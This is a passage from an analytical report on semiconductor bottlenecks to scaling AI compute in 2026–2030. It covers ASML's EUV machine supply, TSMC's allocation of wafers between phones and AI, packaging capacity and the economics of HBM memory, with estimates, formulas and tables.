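In April Fouquet had promised shareholders that ASML would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means". ASML failed partly because its customers' plans changed faster than it could adapt. Jeffrey Hou, a senior vice president at TSMC, said TSMC's forecast of its equipment purchases had risen to 1.5 times the original estimate in early 2026 and 1.9 times by July, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026). TSMC's capex budget for 2026 rose only about 15% in that time, so many of those tools must be for later years. Wei did not mention in his complaint that TSMC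 had asked for much of the equipment late.

Like TSMC, ASML risks expanding to meet demand that then disappears, and it is one step further from the final customer. It ended 2025 with an order backlog of about €39 billion, more than a year's sales, but chipmakers can cancel orders if AI spending falls. ASML now requires down payments that its finance chief, Roger Dassen, described as "enough to hurt" anyone who cancels. Some customers already want to book machines for 2029 and 2030, but ASML is holding off on accepting, partly because it does not want to sell out before other customers have asked to order.

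Higher prices have not closed the gap between supply and demand. 快科技's *光刻机也卖光了！ASML 2028年产能被抢空* (2026) cites a Bank of America forecast that ASML will ship 120 EUV machines in 2028 and that its average selling price will rise about 5%. That is a small increase for a product in such short supply, and chipmakers could probably afford a much larger one.

### From machines to gigawatts

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, has turned the number of machines into a limit on AI. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026), he estimates that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 2 million EUV passes, or about 3.5 machines. (A gigawatt here measures the power that the chips and their data centre draw.)

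The two numbers imply that one machine makes about 570,000 passes a year. Patel assumes 75 wafers an hour, according to user nl, in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a thread on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki. At that speed a machine would have to run 87% of the time:

75 wafers an hour × 8,760 hours × 0.87 = about 570,000 passes a year

The 3.5 machines are not used up. They can make the chips for another gigawatt the next year, so the estimate is best read as 3.5 machines for each gigawatt of yearly production. The general formula is:

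gigawatts a year = machines × passes per machine × AI's share of passes ÷ passes per gigawatt

Patel's limit for 2030 is 200 gigawatts, which at 3.5 machines each requires 700. That is about the size of the whole fleet at the end of 2029, so he reaches 200 only if every EUV machine in the world makes parts for AI and nothing else. The table shows what happens with 700 machines when the assumptions change:

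| Assumption | AI gets 25% of passes | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's figures | 50 GW | 100 GW | 200 GW |
| 110 wafers an hour instead of 75 | 73 GW | 147 GW | 293 GW |
| 165 wafers an hour | 110 GW | 220 GW | 440 GW |
| 2.5 million passes per gigawatt instead of 2 million | 40 GW | 80 GW | 160 GW |
| 1 million passes per gigawatt | 100 GW | 200 GW | 400 GW |

The forum user, who does not claim to be an expert, noticed that ASML rates its recent models at 165 to 220 wafers an hour. Using those speeds instead of Patel's 75 would raise the limit to 400 or 500 gigawatts. But the rating assumes a fairly low dose of light, 30 millijoules per square centimetre, and fabs often use more to get cleaner patterns. At 220 wafers an hour, each wafer takes about 16 seconds. If half of that is exposure and half is moving and aligning the wafer, doubling the dose cuts the speed to about 150 an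 hour and tripling it to about 110. Older machines are slower. Patel's 75 wafers an hour therefore looks somewhat low for 2030, but closer to the real speed than ASML's rating.

Patel's figure of 2 million passes per gigawatt is harder to reconcile with the number of chips a gigawatt can power. A Rubin draws at most 2,300 watts, so if the chips account for half of a data centre's power, a gigawatt supports about 217,000 of them. Each Rubin has two main dies, so a wafer with 60 good dies is enough for 30 Rubins. The 217,000 chips therefore need about 7,200 wafers, or 145,000 passes at 20 per wafer. Even if the chips drew the entire gigawatt, their main dies would need only 290,000 passes, about 15% of his figure.

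The rest would have to come from memory chips, Rubin's input and output dies, ordinary processors, networking chips and wafers that fail. Memory could be a large part of the rest because, although memory makers use EUV on fewer layers, they need many more wafers for each gigawatt. It is still difficult to get from 290,000 to 2 million, and a true figure of 1 million or less would not be surprising.

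Growth depends on how far these limits are from current production. Patel said in March that the United States alone would add roughly 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2026. At his rate, that takes 70 machines, a little under a quarter of the fleet at the start of the year. If AI's share of the fleet rose to half by 2030, annual production could reach 100 gigawatts, growth of about 1.5-fold a year. Three-fold growth in compute would then require computation per watt to double every year. Rubin's computation per watt is 83% higher than Blackwell's, but that improvement took about two years.

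If each gigawatt takes 1 million passes, the same shift to half of all passes would allow 200 gigawatts, or growth of 1.8-fold a year. Computation per watt would then have to rise 1.7-fold a year for compute to grow three-fold. Both calculations overstate the possible growth, because they start from 20 gigawatts added in 2026 and the world added more than that.

Patel's estimate also shows that the machines are a small share of AI's costs. At $200 million each, 3.5 machines cost $700 million. In the same interview, he puts the rent on a gigawatt of computing at $10 billion to $13 billion a year.

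### Getting more from each machine

The quickest remedy is to speed up fabs' existing machines. ASML sells upgrades for them, as well as new models with higher throughput, and Dassen said that together these would significantly increase customers' capacity. 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026) reports that ASML expects its service and upgrade sales to grow about 50% in 2026. A 10% speed-up across a fleet of 450 machines would add as much capacity as 45 new ones, more than half of a year's shipments at the 2027 rate, without requiring new cleanrooms. The table of shipments doesn't include such speed-ups, so output could grow a few percentage points a year faster than the fleet does.

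High-NA EUV machines are newer and have an NA of 0.55. By the formula above, they print features of about 7 nm, so a single pass can replace two or more on the finest layers. But they expose only half the standard area at a time, and AI dies nearly fill that area. A designer would have to split such a die or join two exposures precisely. Each machine costs more than €350 million, and TSMC does not plan to use them in production through 2029, according to Rallies' *TSMC Delays High-NA EUV Adoption Until 2029, Opens Arizona Packaging Plant*. Other chipmakers may start earlier, but High-NA can add little to AI wafer production by 2030.

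### Doing without EUV

Chipmakers can also print fine patterns with DUV machines by splitting one layer into several exposures. For example, the first exposure prints every second line and the next fills in the lines between. China, which export controls have cut off from EUV, makes 7 nm chips this way.

Machine time is a smaller obstacle to replacing EUV with DUV than the extra processing, lost dies and redesign work. The fastest DUV machines expose nearly 300 wafers an hour, so four DUV passes take about as long as one EUV pass at Patel's figure of 75 an hour. But each extra exposure needs its own etching, deposition and inspection, and has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres. Small alignment errors add up and ruin more dies. Replacing all 20 EUV layers on an N3 wafer could add 80 exposures to a process that already has more than 1,000 steps. TSMC would also have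 to redevelop the process and its customers would have to redesign their chips, which would take years.

Fouquet said in Moomoo's *ASML Holding Q3 2025 earnings conference call* (2025) that ASML's customers were replacing multiple DUV exposures with single EUV ones, in both logic and memory. The best DUV machines are in short supply too. ASML planned to ship about 130 of them in 2026 and to raise capacity by about 30% in 2027, the same rate as for EUV.

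A more practical use of DUV is to make AI chips on older nodes, though each wafer provides far less compute. An A100 wafer, made on TSMC's N7, yields about 19 H100e, compared with 265 for a Rubin wafer, although much of that gap comes from chip design. This may still be worthwhile for China, which has no alternative. Patel thinks the country could build a domestic supply chain and expand production independently by 2030. That would add to the world's AI compute without reducing the supply of EUV machines to other chipmakers, but it would start from a small base and with chips several generations behind.

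### Taking machines from other products

TSMC can make more AI chips and fewer phone chips without moving any EUV machines, because both can run on the same line. The shift depends on how the company divides its wafers among customers.

Chipmakers could in principle move lithography machines from memory fabs to logic fabs, but they would lose months to dismantling, transport and requalification. More importantly, AI chips need the memory. AI has made memory scarce, so Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have been booking ASML's capacity, which leaves fewer machines for TSMC. Sending more of ASML's output to TSMC would ease the shortage of processor wafers but worsen the shortage of memory. Terafab could become another large buyer of the same machines.

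### Other tools

As well as blaming ASML, Wei picked out executives from Applied Materials, which makes deposition and other process tools, and Lam Research, which specialises in etching and deposition. TechSpot reports that Applied Materials also has a backlog. A fab needs all these tools in the right proportions, so a missing etcher can idle a line that already has its lithography machines.

Production of deposition and etch tools should be easier to expand than production of lithography machines. Applied Materials, Lam and Tokyo Electron compete in much of this market, and no single part of their machines is as difficult to make as a Zeiss mirror. Inspection depends more heavily on one company, KLA, but there is less evidence of a shortage of inspection tools. Toolmakers have blamed scarce components for their delays, and their suppliers can probably fix that shortage before ASML can open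 its first new building in Eindhoven.

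## Moving wafers from phones and PCs to AI

Leading-edge wafer output is likely to grow only about 15% a year, so AI chip production can grow much faster only if AI gets a larger share of the wafers. TSMC allocates most of these wafers. According to TSMC, smartphones' share of its revenue fell from 32% in the last quarter of 2025 to 22% in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the share from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips and the processors in PCs and servers, rose from 55% to 66%.

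These percentages exaggerate phone makers' losses. TSMC's smartphone revenue in the second quarter of 2026, about $8.8 billion, matched its quarterly average for 2025. Wafer prices have risen, so the same money bought somewhat fewer wafers. But AI's growth has so far used mostly new output and taken few wafers from phones.

### How TSMC rations wafers

TSMC allocates its wafers through planning with customers rather than by auction. This planning begins years before production because engineers design each chip for one particular process. TSMC told investors in January 2026 that it now starts at least two to three years ahead. Customers share their product plans and demand forecasts, though TSMC does not take the forecasts at face value. Cloud companies have also begun asking TSMC directly for capacity.

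A customer's forecast is more believable when it comes with a long-term commitment, and even more so when the customer prepays, because it could lose money by backing out. Nvidia prepaid suppliers for capacity during the chip shortage of 2021. TSMC's contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell how much of the current supply customers have paid for in advance.

Price matters less than it would in most shortages. TSMC calls its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic", and Wei said in July that customers could not survive if he suddenly charged four or five times as much. An analyst on the January call estimated that TSMC's average wafer price had risen around 20% in each of the previous two years, partly because expensive new nodes made up more of its sales. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) forecast a further increase for N3 in the second half of 2026.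 Price rises so far have not brought demand down to supply, so TSMC still has to choose among its customers.

Phone makers benefit from this restraint, because in an open auction AI companies could outbid them for almost any wafer. Doubling wafer prices would raise the price of a B200 by only about 2%. But if a $20,000 wafer yields 500 phone processors, the same doubling would add $40 to the cost of each, which is a lot for a part that might sell for $150.

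TSMC may not always hold back this much. According to supply chain sources cited by Monica Chen (2026) in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, the company asserted its bargaining power more openly on its October earnings call.

Chip size affects when a product can move to a new node. In the simplest model of defects,

share of good dies = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Suppose a new process has 0.2 defects per square centimetre. About 82% of phone chips measuring 1 cm² would work, but only 20% of AI dies measuring 8 cm². Once engineers have cut the defects to 0.05, the figures are 95% and 67%. (AI chips do better than this in practice, because designers include spare circuits and switch off the faulty ones.) Phone makers have therefore usually been the first to adopt a node, while AI companies waited for it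 to mature.

### Why AI customers now come first

This order used to keep the two groups mostly on different production lines. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek moved their best phone chips to N3 from 2023, while Nvidia stayed on variants of N5. In 2026 the main AI chip families are converging on N3, according to SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (2026). Nvidia is moving to it with Rubin, Amazon with Trainium3 and Google with its whole TPU range, while AMD already used it. AI companies now want the same production lines as phone makers.

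SemiAnalysis says that TSMC is giving AI customers clear priority in 2026 because AI has driven most of TSMC's growth, the big AI labs have made commitments that show demand several years ahead, and the phone market is saturated. It adds that AI chips bring in more money because they are large and need complex packaging. A bigger die doesn't by itself raise the price of a wafer, but AI customers often buy TSMC's packaging too, so TSMC earns more per wafer.

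### Two measurements of AI's share

Published estimates of AI's share of leading-edge wafers range from 12% to 86%. They count different things:

| | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 3 to 5 nm, all manufacturers | TSMC's N3 only |
| Period | September 2024 to August 2025 | 2026 and 2027, modelled |
| Products | AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon | AI chips, plus the ordinary processors and network chips that serve them |
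| AI's share | about 12% | just under 60% in 2026, 86% in 2027 |

Epoch AI starts from its estimates of chip sales. For Nvidia and AMD it adds chips and parts that went into inventory, because those used up wafers too. It then converts chips into wafers:

wafers = chips × dies per chip ÷ good dies per wafer

It calculates the total supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated wafer price, then scaling the result up because TSMC makes about 90% of these wafers. That gives 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers for September 2024 through August 2025, a period set four months ahead of the calendar year to allow for the lag between making a die and shipping the finished chip. Twelve per cent of that supply is about 400,000 wafers.

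Many of the inputs are uncertain. Companies don't publish manufacturing yields or what share of their inventory is AI chips, so Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range and runs the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges. It makes no inventory adjustment for Google and Amazon, so it probably underestimates their use. It also leaves out smaller designers.

TSMC's accounts allow a rough check of Epoch AI's estimate of 400,000 wafers. AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens" percentage of the company's 2025 revenue, or about $22 billion if the figure was 18%. That includes packaging, which brought in slightly over 10% of TSMC's total revenue. If AI accounted for between three-quarters and all of the packaging revenue, AI wafers brought in about $9 billion to $13 billion, which is 470,000 to 630,000 wafers at $20,000 each. Epoch AI's figure would grow to about 490,000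 over four months at the pace implied by TSMC's projected 11-fold rise in AI wafers from 2022 to 2026. The two estimates roughly agree, though Epoch AI's may be a little low.

Most of the gap between the 12% and 60% estimates comes from the choice of nodes. SemiAnalysis measures AI's share of N3, the node that AI companies are all moving to, while Epoch AI includes N5, which is also used for many other products. In the second quarter of 2026, N3 brought in 30% of TSMC's wafer revenue, N5 33% and N2 3%. N3 therefore earned 45% of the revenue from these three nodes, but it made up only about 41% of their wafers because N3 wafers cost more than N5 wafers. If AI used 60% of the N3 wafers, it would have about 25% of the wafers on all three nodes. If it also used a fifth of the N5 wafers, roughly its share in 2025, it would have about 36%.

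Some of the remaining difference arises because the middle of 2026 is 16 months after the middle of Epoch AI's period. If AI wafers grew 1.8-fold a year and total supply grew 1.2-fold a year, AI's share would have risen from 12% to about 21%. Counting ordinary processors and network chips, as SemiAnalysis does, would raise it further, but perhaps not to 36%. AI's share of wafers at 5 nm and below in 2026 is therefore probably between a fifth and a bit over a third, depending largely on which chips count as AI.

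### How much further the share can rise

A share of 12% can rise at most 8.3-fold before it reaches 100%, and a share of 86% at most 1.16-fold. The time this takes depends on how fast the share grows:

years left = ln(highest possible share ÷ current share) ÷ ln(yearly growth of the share)

The 1.45-fold row below matches the reallocation rate that Dean's forecast implies. The 60% column shows the case where a substantial part of the wafers still goes to other products.

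| Yearly growth of the share | From 12% to 100% | From 12% to 60% | From 86% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25× | 9.5 years | 7.2 years | 8 months |
| 1.45× | 5.7 years | 4.3 years | 5 months |
| 1.6× | 4.5 years | 3.4 years | 4 months |
| 2× | 3.1 years | 2.3 years | 3 months |

AI's 12% share of the wafers is for a period centred on early 2025, nearly two years ago. Growing 1.45-fold a year from then, it would reach 60% in mid-2029 and 100% in late 2030. At 1.6-fold a year, it would reach 60% in the summer of 2028.

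AI has much less room to increase its share of N3 alone. It cannot gain from idle machines there either, since SemiAnalysis expects the lines to run at over 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. But AI's forecast 86% share of N3 in 2027 partly reflects phone makers moving to N2, which raises AI's share of N3 even if phones get as many wafers overall as before.

Adding N2 to the count lowers AI's share again. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers*, puts N3 capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, and says N2 could reach 140,000 within a year of its start. Suppose that both nodes run at the top of these figures in 2027, and that AI gets 86% of N3 but only 20% of N2:

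(0.86 × 175,000 + 0.20 × 140,000) ÷ 315,000 = 57%

AI's share could then still rise 1.76-fold. This only partly restores the room for growth, because AI chips will follow phones to N2 and A16 within a few years and compete for those wafers too. AMD is already using N2 for the main compute dies of its MI400.

### What phone wafers would add

SemiAnalysis estimates that phone chips will use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. Moving 5% of them to AI would allow about 0.1 million more Rubins or 0.3 million more TPU v7s. Moving 25%, or 109,000 wafers, would allow about 0.7 million more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. Those Rubins would add about 6 million H100e, and the TPUs about 3.5 million. If the world adds 33 million H100e in 2026, moving 25% of the wafers would increase the year's additions by 10% to 19%.

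The estimate looks cautious because it implies only six or seven Rubins per wafer. With 60 good dies per wafer and two main dies in each chip, the same wafers would yield 3.3 million Rubins, nearly five times as many. Rubin also needs input and output dies, ordinary processors and network chips made on N3, and large dies on a fairly new process have more defects. These factors could explain much of the difference, but probably not all of it. The low number of Rubins per wafer also helps explain Patel's high estimate of the EUV passes needed for a gigawatt of chips. At 6.4 Rubins per wafer, the 217,000 Rubins that a gigawatt supports would take about 680,000 passes instead of 145,000.

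At SemiAnalysis's rate, even if TSMC gave AI every N3 wafer that phones use, that would add only about 25 million H100e. This is three-quarters of a year's additions at the 2026 pace, and TSMC could make the switch only once. The extra AI chips would also need memory and packaging.

Weak phone sales could free some of these wafers without anyone being outbid. Phone companies had ordered chips expecting unit sales to grow by a few per cent in 2026, but expensive memory was pushing up the price of phones, and SemiAnalysis already saw signs of a decline of 10% or more. If orders for N3 wafers fell by 10% to 15%, the freed wafers would be enough for about 300,000 to 400,000 Rubins.

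The weakness may not reach high-end phones. Wei said in January that TSMC mostly supplies these phones, whose buyers care less about memory prices, and that those customers had not changed their behaviour. Apple's main supply constraint from July to September that year was still leading-edge capacity for its own chips, according to Joseph Chen (2026), in *Apple says 2nm transition is easing its advanced-node chip constraints*.

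### Who gained and lost in late 2026

Apple's shortage is easing because more of its products are moving to N2. Other phone chip companies also moved their flagship chips to N2 in 2026, more to escape N3, the most heavily booked node, than to improve performance (Liu, 2026, *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs*).

But N2 is filling up too. Only selected flagships have moved to it so far, and according to Liu's *2nm capacity crunch may keep smartphone SoC makers on split-node strategy* (2026), phone chip companies may have to spread their products over more than one node through 2027.

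Wafers are also moving between AI companies. Amazon received more N3 capacity in the third quarter of 2026 after sending more AI designs to production, according to Monica Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026). Her sources say that Nvidia and Apple still dominate TSMC's advanced capacity. Moving a wafer from Nvidia to Amazon doesn't increase AI's share of the total.

US export rules may free a few more wafers. A rule that took effect on 19 November led TSMC to stop taking some advanced orders from Chinese designers of AI chips, according to *中国メーカー独自SoC「玄戒O3」に危機？* (2026), a post on the Japanese technology blog すまほん!! that cites Reuters. Advanced phone chips designed by Chinese companies now need a US licence too. AI's share of wafers would rise if TSMC gave the wafers for those phone chips to American AI companies, but not if it only moved wafers from Chinese AI chip designers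 to American ones.

### What slows the shift

Phone makers will not readily give up their wafers. Apple is one of TSMC's two most important customers, and phone companies that commit early to N2 have a claim on capacity that AI companies will also want. Wei said in January that TSMC still had to supply phone makers with "a lot of wafers".

AI accelerators also compete for wafers with other chips that AI needs. Agents need ordinary processors to run tools and coordinate their work, and Wei said in July that this was creating more demand for silicon on top of AI accelerators. These processors use the same leading-edge nodes as Nvidia's and Google's AI chips, and so do many of the network chips that connect them. TSMC works with customers to keep the supply of each in balance, since an AI chip is of little use without the others. Only accelerators add H100e, so if AI took 60% of N3 wafers and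 a quarter of those went to processors and network chips, 45% of N3 wafers would be left to add H100e.

TSMC seems unlikely to limit AI's share just to keep a varied set of customers. When an analyst asked in July about its growing dependence on a few large companies, Wei answered, "No, that's not our concern", and pointed to the many new companies in AI. TSMC has a better reason to keep supplying phone makers. If it turned them away, they would have to go to Samsung or Intel, and their orders would help pay for a rival's progress. Wei said in October that TSMC did not intend to leave business opportunities to others, according to 张. Phone makers also help TSMC by buying small chips from a new node while its defect rate is still too high for most AI dies.

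TSMC's forecasts suggest that the shift to AI will be slower than it has been recently. In January TSMC expected AI accelerator revenue to grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year from 2024 to 2029, and total revenue by about 25%. If AI revenue grows 57% a year, its share of the total rises 1.26-fold a year (1.57 ÷ 1.25), from about 18% in 2025 to 45% in 2029. In July Wei said AI growth would be stronger than the January forecast, but gave no new number.

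Counting wafers gives a similar rate. If accelerators use 21% of wafers at 5 nm and below in 2026 and 45% to 60% in 2030, their share grows 1.2- to 1.3-fold a year, well below the 1.45-fold that Dean's forecast implies. Much of the increase will probably come before 2029, because there are more wafers left to move to AI in the early years.

### Are chips or electricity the limit?

A larger share of wafers helps only if data centres can power the extra chips. When Wei asked cloud companies about this, they told him they had started working on their power supply five or six years earlier. They said TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck and he should not worry about anything else. Wei told investors in January that TSMC had also looked into the supply of turbines, nuclear plants, cooling systems and server racks and had found no problem so far. When asked about power consumption, he said it was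 not yet the limit.

The cloud companies had a reason to say this, since a customer that admits it lacks electricity gives TSMC a reason to send its wafers to someone else. TSMC has a stronger interest in getting the answer right because it bears the cost of idle fabs. It sent teams to inspect US power supplies and data centres, and in October it found that demand still exceeded supply after allowing for electricity, construction and customers' finances, as 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027.

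Stratechery adds that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had all reported more demand for computing than they could meet. This is weaker evidence, because a cloud company can run short of computing when it lacks either chips or data centres with power. Google's finance chief said the company was adding capacity through both faster server installation and data centre construction.

Rental prices are better evidence of whether chips or electricity is scarce. SemiAnalysis reported in March that the price of renting AI chips at short notice kept rising, even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. If electricity were the main limit and new chips were plentiful, operators would replace Hoppers with chips that do more work per watt, and rents for Hoppers should fall. Rising rents suggest that new chips were too scarce to replace them. The evidence is indirect, since demand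 could have grown fast enough to raise rents for every kind of chip.

SemiAnalysis says the main limit on AI compute has changed over time. Packaging and data centre power held the industry back in earlier years, and it still counted data centres and power among the major constraints in 2026. Individual sites can also lack a grid connection even while chips are short worldwide. For total AI compute, though, the evidence suggests that silicon is the tighter limit through 2027. Wang reported that Wei said in June, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck", but TSMC's customers said it already was one.

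## Memory and packaging

Giving AI chips a larger share of logic wafers adds to AI compute only if memory makers can supply enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the extra dies and packaging firms can join the memory to the dies. Memory and packaging limited production until 2025, and memory may limit it again in 2027.

### Why a processor die needs both

A processor die holds at most a few hundred megabytes of memory, while the parameters of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes, so the chip has to fetch them from outside the die for every token. A model with 100 billion parameters of 8 bits each takes up 100 GB. If it answers one user at a time, the HBM on a B200, which delivers about 8,000 GB a second, is fast enough for 80 tokens a second, while ordinary server memory, at roughly 600 GB a second, is fast enough for six. Serving many users at once lets the chip reuse each parameter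 it fetches, but HBM still delivers data 13 times as fast.

HBM is fast because it transfers data over many lines at once. A memory maker stacks 8 or 12 dies of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, on top of a base die and connects them with vertical wires through the silicon. An HBM4 stack, the newest type, has 2,048 data lines, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module. A circuit board can't fit that many wires between two chips, so in CoWoS packaging, TSMC sets the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring. It then mounts the assembly on a substrate that connects it to the board.

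Each chip design needs the three inputs in set proportions, so the scarcest one determines output:

finished chips = the smallest of (dies ÷ dies per chip), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packages)

Each Nvidia Rubin chip has two main dies and eight HBM stacks. If suppliers deliver 12 million dies, 40 million stacks and packaging for 5.5 million chips, Nvidia can finish only 5 million, because the stacks run out first. Doubling the number of dies would not increase output.

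### What limited production in 2025

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and more than 90% of its HBM memory by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI infers from these estimates that packaging and memory, rather than logic, were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

The evidence of scarcity is stronger for packaging than for memory. For CoWoS, Epoch AI compares the number of wafers the four companies' chips needed with the number the packaging lines could process, about 580,000 to 625,000, so a share above 90% means the lines were nearly full. For HBM, it calculates the companies' share of total sales rather than capacity, using Micron's market estimates of $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Since almost all HBM goes into AI chips, the biggest designers would buy most of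 it even in a glut. Asia Business Daily reported that SK Hynix told investors in October 2025 that its HBM had been sold out since 2023, which is better evidence of scarcity. SK Hynix then had over half of the HBM market, and Samsung and Micron had roughly a quarter each, according to TrendForce estimates cited by Notebookcheck.

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity. Outside estimates count the wafers on which it assembles packages:

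| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6× |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× |
| 2026 | about 130,000 | 1.9× |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | 1.5× |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 1.3× |

Epoch AI compiled the figures up to 2025 from industry sources. The 2026 and 2028 figures come from *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026), a newsletter item based on a Taiwanese news report. The 2027 figure is market talk relayed in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Monica Chen, 2026). These figures are at least consistent with TSMC's forecast of over 80% growth a year, since growth at that rate to 200,000 wafers in 2027 implies a starting point of about 11,000 in 2022.

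Packaging uses more wafers than logic does. In 2025 the four designers needed about 400,000 logic wafers but some 550,000 CoWoS wafers, because each package must also hold the HBM. Larger packages will fit less neatly on a round wafer. By area alone, a wafer has room for fewer than 15 of today's largest packages, at 5.5 reticles, and fewer than six of the future 14-reticle ones. TSMC is therefore developing a version of CoWoS that uses rectangular panels, which waste less space at the edges. According to 张, the aim is to control costs.

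### How the shortage moved in 2026

By March 2026 SemiAnalysis judged that logic wafers had replaced packaging as the main bottleneck, and that memory would be next. TSMC had expanded CoWoS packaging far faster than any fab can grow, and its customers had found alternatives. Packaging specialists such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States can do some of the work, and Nvidia turned to Amkor to package H200s meant for China.

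Intel offers a different method, EMIB, which embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate where two dies meet instead of laying a large interposer under all the dies. Amazon is adopting it for Trainium and Google for the TPU, to different degrees. Joseph Chen (2026) reported in *C.C. Wei on EMIB, memory envy* that Wei has rejected the idea that such rivals threaten TSMC's packaging business.

Later reports suggest the easing was smaller. In July Wei still called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September supply chain sources told Monica Chen that CoWoS, N3 and N2 were all in short supply. In October TSMC was reportedly considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%, though it had not confirmed this (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*).

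Part of the strain comes from bigger packages with more HBM, which take longer to test and reduce the number each tool can process in an hour (HardverFokusz.hu, *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása*, 2026). Ordinary processors are also starting to compete for the same lines. Morgan Stanley forecasts that demand for processors to run agents will raise AMD's share of CoWoS in 2027 (cited in Yang, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, 2026).

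SemiAnalysis's account can still be right, because SemiAnalysis also argued that TSMC has no reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafers can fill. If TSMC sizes the two to match, both will be full at the same time. CoWoS capacity is due to double between the end of 2026 and 2028, or grow 1.4-fold a year. If leading-edge capacity grows 15% a year and AI's share of it grows 1.2- to 1.3-fold a year, the supply of AI logic wafers will grow 1.4- to 1.5-fold a year, about as fast as packaging capacity.

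Packaging is also easier to expand. Its tools arrive six to nine months after an order, none is an EUV machine, and other companies can take some of the work. But a new plant takes three years to ramp up, according to HardverFokusz.hu, and TSMC expected to begin work on its first packaging plant in Arizona only in 2026, according to index.vn. Packaging capacity will probably stay tight through 2028 without falling far behind logic.

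### HBM against ordinary memory

Memory makers face an allocation problem like TSMC's, because a DRAM fab can make either HBM or ordinary memory. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit. SemiAnalysis expected the ratio to approach four as the industry moved to HBM4 in 2026, and to rise further with HBM4E in 2027. HBM needs the extra area because its vertical wires and wide interface take up space on each die, and because a single bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer has a 99% chance of surviving, 92% of 8-layer stacks work but only 89% of 12-layer ones.

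SemiAnalysis's figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of the DRAM bits that customers want in 2026. HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit as other DRAM, so it would need roughly a quarter of DRAM wafers. AI's share of N3 wafers is already near 60%, so there seems to be much more room to shift DRAM wafers to AI.

AI servers need ordinary memory as well as HBM. Each Vera processor in Nvidia's new racks has 1,536 GB of it, three times as much as its predecessor. The chairman of Adata, which makes memory modules, expects HBM and AI servers to take about 70% of DRAM capacity in 2027, according to 鲍's *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”，应验“明年是存储最短缺年份”*.

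Weaker sales of phones, PCs and other consumer devices would free some memory. SemiAnalysis estimated how much, in gigabits (Gb):

| Fall in consumer shipments | Memory freed (million Gb) | Share of 2026 DRAM demand | Extra HBM if makers converted all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11,076 | 3% | 8–11% |
| 25% | 27,690 | 7% | 20–27% |
| 50% | 55,390 | 14% | 40–53% |

The last column follows from the ratio of wafer area. SemiAnalysis notes that a 25% fall in phone sales would free ordinary memory bits equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, but the same wafers would yield only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM. Converting them would also require extra stacking equipment. SemiAnalysis thought a fall of 10% to 15% most likely and believed that memory makers had already planned for it, so weak phone sales would not bring much relief.

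### Why ordinary memory became the better business

A memory maker choosing between the two products compares what a wafer earns:

income per wafer = price per bit × bits per wafer

An HBM wafer holds a third as many bits as an ordinary DRAM wafer, so HBM has to sell for three times as much per bit to earn the same revenue per wafer. That multiple rises to four once HBM needs four times the wafer area per bit. The price has to be higher still to cover the cost of stacking.

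HBM used to earn that premium easily. But makers and customers fix most HBM prices in advance, and in 2026 the price of ordinary DRAM soared. By March, profit margins on ordinary DRAM had approached or passed those on contracted HBM, so memory makers had less reason to convert lines to HBM just as AI companies wanted more of it. SemiAnalysis predicted that customers would have to pay more for HBM in the next round of contracts.

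That seems to have happened. In October SK Hynix said it had agreed 2027 prices and volumes with its main customers, on terms that fully reflected HBM4's higher value. It expected the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM to narrow significantly, according to *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"* (박, 2026). The gap may not close completely, so ordinary DRAM may remain more profitable than HBM in 2027.

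### New memory fabs

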